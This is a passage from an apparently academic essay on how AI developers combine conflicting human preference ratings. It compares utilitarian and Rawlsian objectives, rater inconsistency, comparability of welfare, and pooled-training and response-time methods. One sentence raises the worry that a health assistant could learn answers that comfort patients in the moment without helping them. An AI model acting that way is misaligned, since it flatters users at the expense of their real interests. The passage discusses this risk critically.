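But the argument supports a guarantee, which is different from maximising the lowest score. Suppose people are divided among three moral views. Those who hold view A want the chatbot to express only that view, even to people who disagree with it. The other two groups mainly want help that respects their own values.

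| Policy | View A | View B | View C | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room for every view | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| View A for everyone | 10 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Under the first policy, supporters of A get all the help they want in their own conversations. They rate the policy 2 only because other people get different answers. A developer that maximises the lowest score therefore imposes A on everyone, which liberty of conscience is meant to prevent. Rawls would not count their complaint. In a passage Chang quotes, he wrote that an "abhorrence for certain religious or sexual practices" has no weight when we decide what others may do.

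Dworkin reached a similar guarantee from the utilitarian side. His *right to moral independence* protects people from losing a liberty just because others find their way of life contemptible. He called rights "trumps" over the general welfare because officials must respect them even when overriding them would satisfy more preferences. Someone can therefore start from either Harsanyi's average or Rawls's original position and arrive at a limit on what raters may decide for one another.

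The guarantee protects rater 5's freedom to believe in antibiotics, but it doesn't require the chatbot to agree. It doesn't entitle anyone to help with hurting other people, since Rawls allowed a society to restrict a liberty to protect other basic liberties. It is also weaker when applied to a company's product, because a chatbot that declines to write a prayer doesn't ban a religion, and the user can write the prayer or try another chatbot. It would be much stronger if what most people can read or publish came to depend on a few models.

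People may often find more than one answer acceptable, which a single ranking doesn't show. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 questions about life in their country. Each question had three answers, and three people judged each answer separately as acceptable or not. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. The paper gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

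The paper interprets the 79% as a sign that people see questions from different cultural or historical viewpoints. The figure alone is weak evidence for this, because participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The study does show that people who must pick one favourite answer may be willing to accept another, so a developer can often accommodate several views without giving anyone answers they find unacceptable.

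A company sometimes has to make a choice that cannot satisfy everyone, such as whether its model will report a user who seems to be planning a crime. Coyne's mini-legislature is more promising for questions like this. If a majority of five representatives decided each yes-or-no question, an observer with an equal chance of being any of them would get their way at least 60% of the time. This supports majority rule when everyone has about the same amount at stake. Rawls would want to protect basic liberties from the majority. Both arguments then apply to how a decision is made and to the people who must live with it, and neither requires the developer to treat moral opinions as amounts of benefit.

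### Evidence that ratings may not be preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have no opinion on what they are asked to judge. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people will answer survey questions about things they have never thought about, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form judgements on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

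Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two datasets. In PRISM, which records how people scored their conversations with language models, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as showing no real opinion and 14 as judgements made up on the spot. In one of those 14, a rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

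In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, researchers compared the harm scores people gave to requests that meant the same thing but used different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the maximum score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in other technical language.

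These errors did not seem to be random, so averaging over many raters might not cancel them out. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. That bias helps explain why removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. Age, politics and other personal traits were weak predictors of inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily avoid the problem by hiring raters with particular traits.

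These results do not show that the remaining raters were right. Someone who rates almost every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may account for part of the difference between the two halves. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. But if nearly a fifth of verdicts depend on whose labels the developer keeps, the developer should find out what the labels mean before choosing whether to add them or take the minimum.

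It is also not enough for each rater to be consistent. One rater may understand "helpful" as informative, another as comforting and a third as practical. Even if each applies their own meaning reliably, an average of their scores would mix three different qualities.

For Harsanyi, a label with no opinion behind it gives the observer no preference to take on. The worst-group objective has a more practical problem, because if the same person could give a greeting a 10 or a 100, the lowest score in a set may simply come from someone who was in a bad mood.

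### When the arguments carry over

The gap between ratings and life prospects is much smaller when people rate how well a model served them. A patient can report whether a medical chatbot's advice helped, and a claimant can report whether a chatbot helped them get the money they were due. These people live with the results, so it makes sense for Harsanyi's observer to imagine an equal chance of being each of them.

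Ghafouri and colleagues worry that a health assistant could learn to give patients answers that comfort them in the moment rather than help them over time. Asking patients to rate the answers again a month later would bring the ratings closer to the informed preferences that Harsanyi wanted to count. The developer would also have to look for people who gave up on the assistant or never responded, since they may be the ones it served worst. Finally, the developer would need to know how much each person gained or lost, which a choice between two answers may not reveal.

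Rawls's argument also requires that the system be important enough to fall under his principles, and that the developer measure what people can do or have because of it, such as the benefits they receive or the appeals they can make. A claimant who is still missing half of their money would count as badly off even if they were satisfied.

Coyne recommends separating the questions that developers now tend to combine and putting each to the right people. For an automated benefits system, claimants could report what happened to them, specialists could check whether the system stated the rules correctly, and a representative panel could decide how cautious the system should be when a case is unclear. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed over how to combine information about people's lives, and only the claimants' reports are information of that kind.

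## Whether preference data contain the quantities each objective needs

Suppose everyone who labels answers will also be affected by the results, and reports only which answer is better for them. The developer then knows what each person prefers. To choose among models X, Y and Z, it also has to compare different people's welfare, and each objective requires a different kind of comparison.

### Gains, levels and zero points

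Arrow proved in 1951 that if we know only how each person ranks the options, no general rule for ranking them on everyone's behalf can at once respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one person a dictator. Sen showed that more rules become possible once we can compare people's welfare to some extent. The economists Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts then worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows. The table is based on a summary by Hall and colleagues.

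| What we can compare between people | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Under X, group 2 is worse off than group 1 | Minimum |
| Gains | In a move from Y to X, group 1 gains twice what group 2 loses | Sum |
| Proportional changes from each person's own zero point | A move from Y to X raises group 1's score by two thirds and cuts group 2's by two thirds | Product |
| Levels and gains | Both of the first two examples | Average, adjusted for inequality |

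Comparisons of welfare levels alone would also permit a rule based only on the best-off group, or only on the median one. To single out the worst-off group, we have to add the moral condition that narrowing the gap between a better-off and a worse-off person, without reversing their order, never makes things worse.

Shilov and colleagues point out that choices among gambles do not supply the zero point that the product of utilities needs. Without an agreed zero, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again, and the only rules that meet his other conditions make one person a dictator.

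To see what each objective relies on, we can change the scores in the running example without changing any group's ranking of the models. Multiplying group 2's scores by 5 gives (10, 5) for X, (6, 15) for Y and (4, 20) for Z. Adding 10 to group 2's original scores instead gives (10, 11), (6, 13) and (4, 14).

| Change | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | Y | Z |
| Multiply group 2's scores by 5 | Z | Y | Y |
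| Add 10 to group 2's scores | X | X | X |
| Take the square root of everyone's scores | Y | Y | Z |

Adding 10 to group 2's scores does not change how the sum ranks the models, because it raises every model's total equally. Multiplying group 2's scores by five can change that ranking, because it changes how much group 2 loses for each point that group 1 gains. The same multiplication does not change how the product ranks the models, because every product becomes five times as large, but adding 10 can, because it makes group 2's losses proportionally smaller. Both changes can affect the minimum, because both can change who is worst off. After we add 10, group 1 has the lower score under all three models, so the worst-group objective selects X, the model that group 1 likes best. Taking square roots does not change which model has the highest minimum, because it keeps the scores in the same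 order.

A developer who maximises the total above a common floor needs comparisons of gains to work out the total and comparisons of levels to tell whether each group has reached the floor.

### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so preference labels don't determine the scores' zero point, which can differ between prompts and between groups.

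Preference comparisons don't determine the constant that can be added to all of a group's scores. This doesn't affect ordinary training, because the constant multiplies each exp(r/β) by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. It also doesn't affect which policy maximizes the sum of the groups' scores, but it can change which one maximizes their product or minimum. When Chakraborty and colleagues train on the group with the lowest average score, something other than the comparisons, such as the reward models' starting weights, therefore helps determine which group counts as worst served.

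The scale is uncertain for a different reason. Let c stand for how consistently a person chooses the answer that is better for them:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−c × (u(A) − u(B)))]

Labels can identify only the product of the difference in utility and c, which measures how consistently a group's choices follow its preferences. Suppose group 1 chooses answer A 73% of the time and group 2 chooses answer B 95% of the time, so the fitted gaps are about 1 and 3. Group 2 may care three times as much, or both groups may care equally and group 2 may have chosen more carefully because the company paid it by the hour and paid group 1 by the label. Adding the fitted gaps favours B in either case, but this result is justified only if group 2 does care more.

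Labels contain information about how much people care only because people are inconsistent. Someone who always chose the better answer would give the same label whether it was slightly or vastly better. Most methods for recovering average utility from noisy choices therefore assume that c is the same for everybody.

### Common fixes and what they assume

A developer can rescale each group's scores to run from 0 to 1, or to have the same spread. The result may then depend on which bad options are included, as it did when a useless fourth model broke the tie among X, Y and Z. Rescaling also rests on the moral assumption that everyone has the same amount at stake. Someone who cares only whether the chatbot uses British spelling would count as much as someone who could be harmed by a wrong dose.

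Another fix is to subtract the reference model's score from every other score, which cancels the arbitrary constants they share. The sum's ranking stays the same, but the product now takes the reference model as its zero, which favours groups that this model already serves well. The minimum now gives priority to the group that has gained least, rather than the group with the lowest score. Suppose the reference model scores 4 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. The gains are (6, 1) for X, (2, 3) for Y and (0, 4) for Z, so the worst-group objective selects Y. It rejects Z, the best model for the group that started at 0, because the group that started at 4 would gain nothing. This makes sense only if the groups started equally well off or if earlier advantages don't matter, and Rawls would hardly have accepted the second assumption.

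Developers can also replace scores with win rates, meaning how often each group prefers the new model's answers to the reference model's. Every win rate lies between 0% and 100%, but this shared range doesn't make them comparable across groups, because a win counts the same whether it spares someone a clumsy sentence or a dangerous mistake.

### What pooled training maximises

Halpern and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, the share of comparisons it predicts an answer will win equals the share the answer actually wins. If it predicted too few wins, raising that answer's reward would improve the fit. An answer's predicted share of wins against a given set of rivals always rises with its reward, so the answers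 that win most often must have the highest rewards. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any reward. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.

Borda scores can reverse the order the sum gives. Suppose group 2 makes up 60% of the population, a point means the same to everyone, and people choose between X, Y and Z according to the Bradley–Terry formula with c = 1.

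| Candidate | Average utility | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| X | **4.6** | 44.6% |
| Y | 4.2 | 52.5% |
| Z | 4.0 | **52.9%** |

Group 1 gains four points from having X instead of Y, so its members choose X 98% of the time. A gain of forty points could raise that to at most 100%, so the extra benefit would barely change the labels. Group 2's smaller losses still produce a solid majority of votes against X.

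*The Sign Estimator* calculates how much pooled training discounts strong preferences when the differences between the compared answers follow a bell curve. Each person's influence is proportional to p × (1 − p), averaged over the comparisons, where p is their chance of choosing the first answer. This product is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.05 for someone who chooses the same answer 95% of the time. The people who care most or know most about the question therefore have the least influence.

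The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In the example, adding a near-copy of Y would make Y win, because Z does worse against Y than against X. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies, since they can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. A developer can give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but then has to decide what counts as resemblance.

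Some developers replace the labels for each pair of answers with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by their number of head-to-head wins. Y would then come first, because it beats X by 54% to 46% and Z by 51% to 49%. The sum, pooled labels and majority choices therefore lead to three different models from the same population.

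A simple reward model can reverse a preference that everyone shares. If it scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed text features, the same weights have to fit every comparison, and the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous one wrong. Respect for unanimity is one of the three premises of Harsanyi's theorem, which is used to defend adding up utilities, so a developer cannot assume that pooled training meets the theorem's conditions.

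### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by a method's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average the method achieves. In the example, pooled training achieves an average utility of 4.0 when 4.6 is possible, a ratio of 1.15. Worst-case ratios are higher. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same c, and that each person makes one comparison. The table gives their bounds for three values of c when there are many possible answers and no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

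| c | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Ratio that no method can guarantee to beat | Upper limit for pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bounds get worse as people become more consistent, because consistent choices reveal less about how much people care.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that c = 5 and that about 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer. Everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The first group chooses A almost every time, and everyone else rejects it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. A's average utility is about 0.025, compared with about 0.01 for every other answer, but the labels don't show which answer is A. More people would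 not help if each still made only one comparison.

The penalty for straying from the reference model can make pooled training much worse. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference model almost never writes. The reward model then scores two other answers mainly by how often each loses to the popular one, and may rank them wrongly. Making the popular answer common would incur a large penalty, so training instead chooses between the two misranked answers. In such cases the loss can grow exponentially with c.

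*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this by skipping the reward model. It trains a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time over those of any permitted rival. The name refers to Nash's work on equilibrium in games, not to maximising the product of people's utilities. Even with the limit on straying from the reference model, the method's distortion never exceeds the value in the third column of the table, which is the best guarantee any method can offer from one comparison per person. In the running example it would select Y, which wins both of its contests.

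These bounds describe worst-case populations, and the loss may be much smaller for ordinary ones. Halpern and colleagues list a 2026 follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

### Asking each person more than once

Objectives that depend on distribution need still more information. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but the product and the minimum are both higher for the first answer. If each person compares the two once, they split 50–50. They would also split 50–50 if both answers were worth 2 to everyone, in which case every objective would rank the answers equally.

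A second comparison from each person can show whether people are indifferent or divided. If they are indifferent, each person's two choices match half the time. If they are divided and c = 1, each person picks their own favourite 73% of the time, so their two choices match about 61% of the time. People may remember their first choice, so the developer would do better to use a different pair of answers that raises the same disagreement.

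*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves a much stronger result. One comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, and two are enough to recover the entire distribution of preferences. One comparison is also enough for the entire distribution if people say whether they prefer an answer *strongly*. The proof relies on three conditions:

- Each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as its length or politeness.
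- Everyone's list of weights has the same overall length, in the geometric sense.
- The developer can construct pairs of answers that differ in any combination of features.

The claim about averages seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues, who showed that one comparison per person can make the best answer impossible to identify. The second condition, that everyone's weights have the same length, explains much of the difference. Under this condition, people can disagree about which features matter, but nobody can care more than anybody else overall. That excludes a population in which a few people have a great deal at stake and the rest have almost nothing. The theorem therefore assumes that everyone cares equally, much as rescaling everybody's scores does, and provides no way to measure how much each person cares.

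The theorem also leaves the developer to choose the zero point of utility. In this model, a person's utility is zero when the weighted features add up to zero. Moving that point for everyone would leave all their comparisons unchanged, but it could change which answer has the highest product of utilities. The number of people required is another practical obstacle. Estimating the average takes relatively few people, but the paper's upper bound on the number needed to estimate how lopsided preferences are, with two comparisons per person, grows with the eleventh power of the number of features.

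Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, drop the assumption that utilities follow a formula and ask how often each person must repeat a comparison before we can rank AI models by average utility. The obvious method is to estimate each person's utilities, cut any impossible values back to the allowed limit and take the average, but cutting values back biases the result. If the true difference between two models' utilities is 1, the largest allowed, estimates above 1 are cut back to 1 while estimates below 1 are unchanged, so the average is too low. With this method, halving the gap between two models' average utilities can quadruple the number of repetitions needed to rank them.

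Their better methods need only a fixed number of extra repetitions each time the gap halves, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. One of these methods counts each person's wins differently. Suppose someone prefers the first model in four of five comparisons. The usual estimate of the gap, with c = 1, is log(4/1) = 1.39. The new estimate is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) − 1 = 1.08. For five wins out of five, the usual formula gives infinity and the new one gives 2.28. These figures are poor estimates for any one person, but their errors almost cancel when we average over many people.

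This works only if people answer afresh each time and the developer already knows c, which must be the same for everyone. It also requires data that companies rarely collect. LM Arena, a website where people compare AI models, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset, or fewer than three per user.

### Getting more from a single answer

*The Sign Estimator* keeps to one comparison per person but changes the training formula so that the reward model learns only which answer the majority prefers, not how often each answer wins. This recovers the order of the average utilities if individual differences are symmetrical, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, somebody else likes it less by the same amount. Under that condition, two answers with the same average utility each win half the time, so any majority prefers the answer with the higher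 average. In tests on simulated people modelled on real ones, the method disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for ordinary training.

Symmetry fails when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Both the old and new methods can fail in the paper's example, where a slight preference among 70% of users outvotes serious harm to the other 30%. Such cases would worry both Harsanyi and Rawls, so the method works best where the two would disagree least. It also recovers only a ranking, so a developer can't use it to weigh the sizes of gains and losses, as Harsanyi's objective requires, or to identify the worst-off group, as Rawls's requires.

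Another approach is to ask people to choose the best of three answers. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same is true of a second population split between B, A, C and C, A, B. But when people choose among all three, nobody in the first population picks B and nobody in the second picks A. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices cannot show how people's utilities for different answers are correlated, even if those utilities are normally distributed, and uses best-of-three choices to recover the correlations. It still fixes the zero and scale of utility by convention. It subtracts each person's average utility over all the answers, which removes any information about who is better off.

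Response times may also show how much people care. Psychologists often describe a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches a threshold. When a preference is stronger, the evidence builds up faster and the choice is quicker. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to recover average utility from one anonymous choice per person, weighting each choice according to how long it took. The response times of the few people who badly want answer A could reveal the strength of their preference, which a 50–50 split conceals.

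Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. With c = 1, someone for whom one answer is 5 points better picks the worse one about once in 150 comparisons, and someone for whom it is 10 points better does so about once in 22,000. Telling these people apart from their choices alone would take many labels. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that errors in ordinary preference learning can grow exponentially with reward size, but grow much more slowly when the method also uses response times. Its experiments used preferences about images. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that response times also help predict choices people have not yet made.

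The weak point is Echenique and colleagues' assumption that everyone has the same threshold. Suppose two people have equally strong preferences, but one requires twice as much evidence before deciding. In the model, the hasty person picks the better answer 88% of the time, while the careful person picks it 98% of the time and takes about two and a half times as long. A developer who looked only at the choices would think the careful person cared twice as much, while one who relied on speed might think the careful person cared less. Response times also include reading time, so a rater who spends two minutes on a comparison may simply have two long answers to read. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but their real-world test used choices about receiving money sooner or later, which take little reading.

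Even perfect timing data would show only how much better one answer is than another. That helps a developer maximize the sum of utilities, but maximizing the minimum also requires knowing who is worse off.

### How large an error would change the choice

A developer who cannot fix the scale or the zero exactly can still work out how wrong they would have to be before a different model won. For the running example with groups of equal size, the limits are:

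| Objective | Choice | Changes if we multiply group 2's scores by | Changes if we add to group 2's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X | more than 2 | never |
| Product | Y | never | more than 2, or less than −1 |
| Minimum | Z | more than 1⅓ | more than 1 |

The case for X therefore holds despite considerable uncertainty about scale, and fails only if a point means more than twice as much to group 2 as to group 1. The case for Z is less robust, since it fails if group 2 is just over one point better off than its scores indicate.

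To maximize the sum of utilities, the developer could give both groups a few extra comparisons that it has reason to think they care about equally, and check whether one group chooses more consistently. To maximize the minimum, it needs evidence from outside the labels about how well off each group is, such as whether claimants received their money or patients recovered. Rawls meant his list of primary goods to provide this kind of evidence for a whole society.

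Hall and colleagues recommend that designers state in a system's specification which comparisons between people they have assumed. For an AI model, they might write: "We added the groups' scores because we judged that a point means about as much to each group. We would choose differently if a point meant more than twice as much to group 2." People in group 2 could then dispute that judgement, which they cannot do if it is hidden in a normalisation step.
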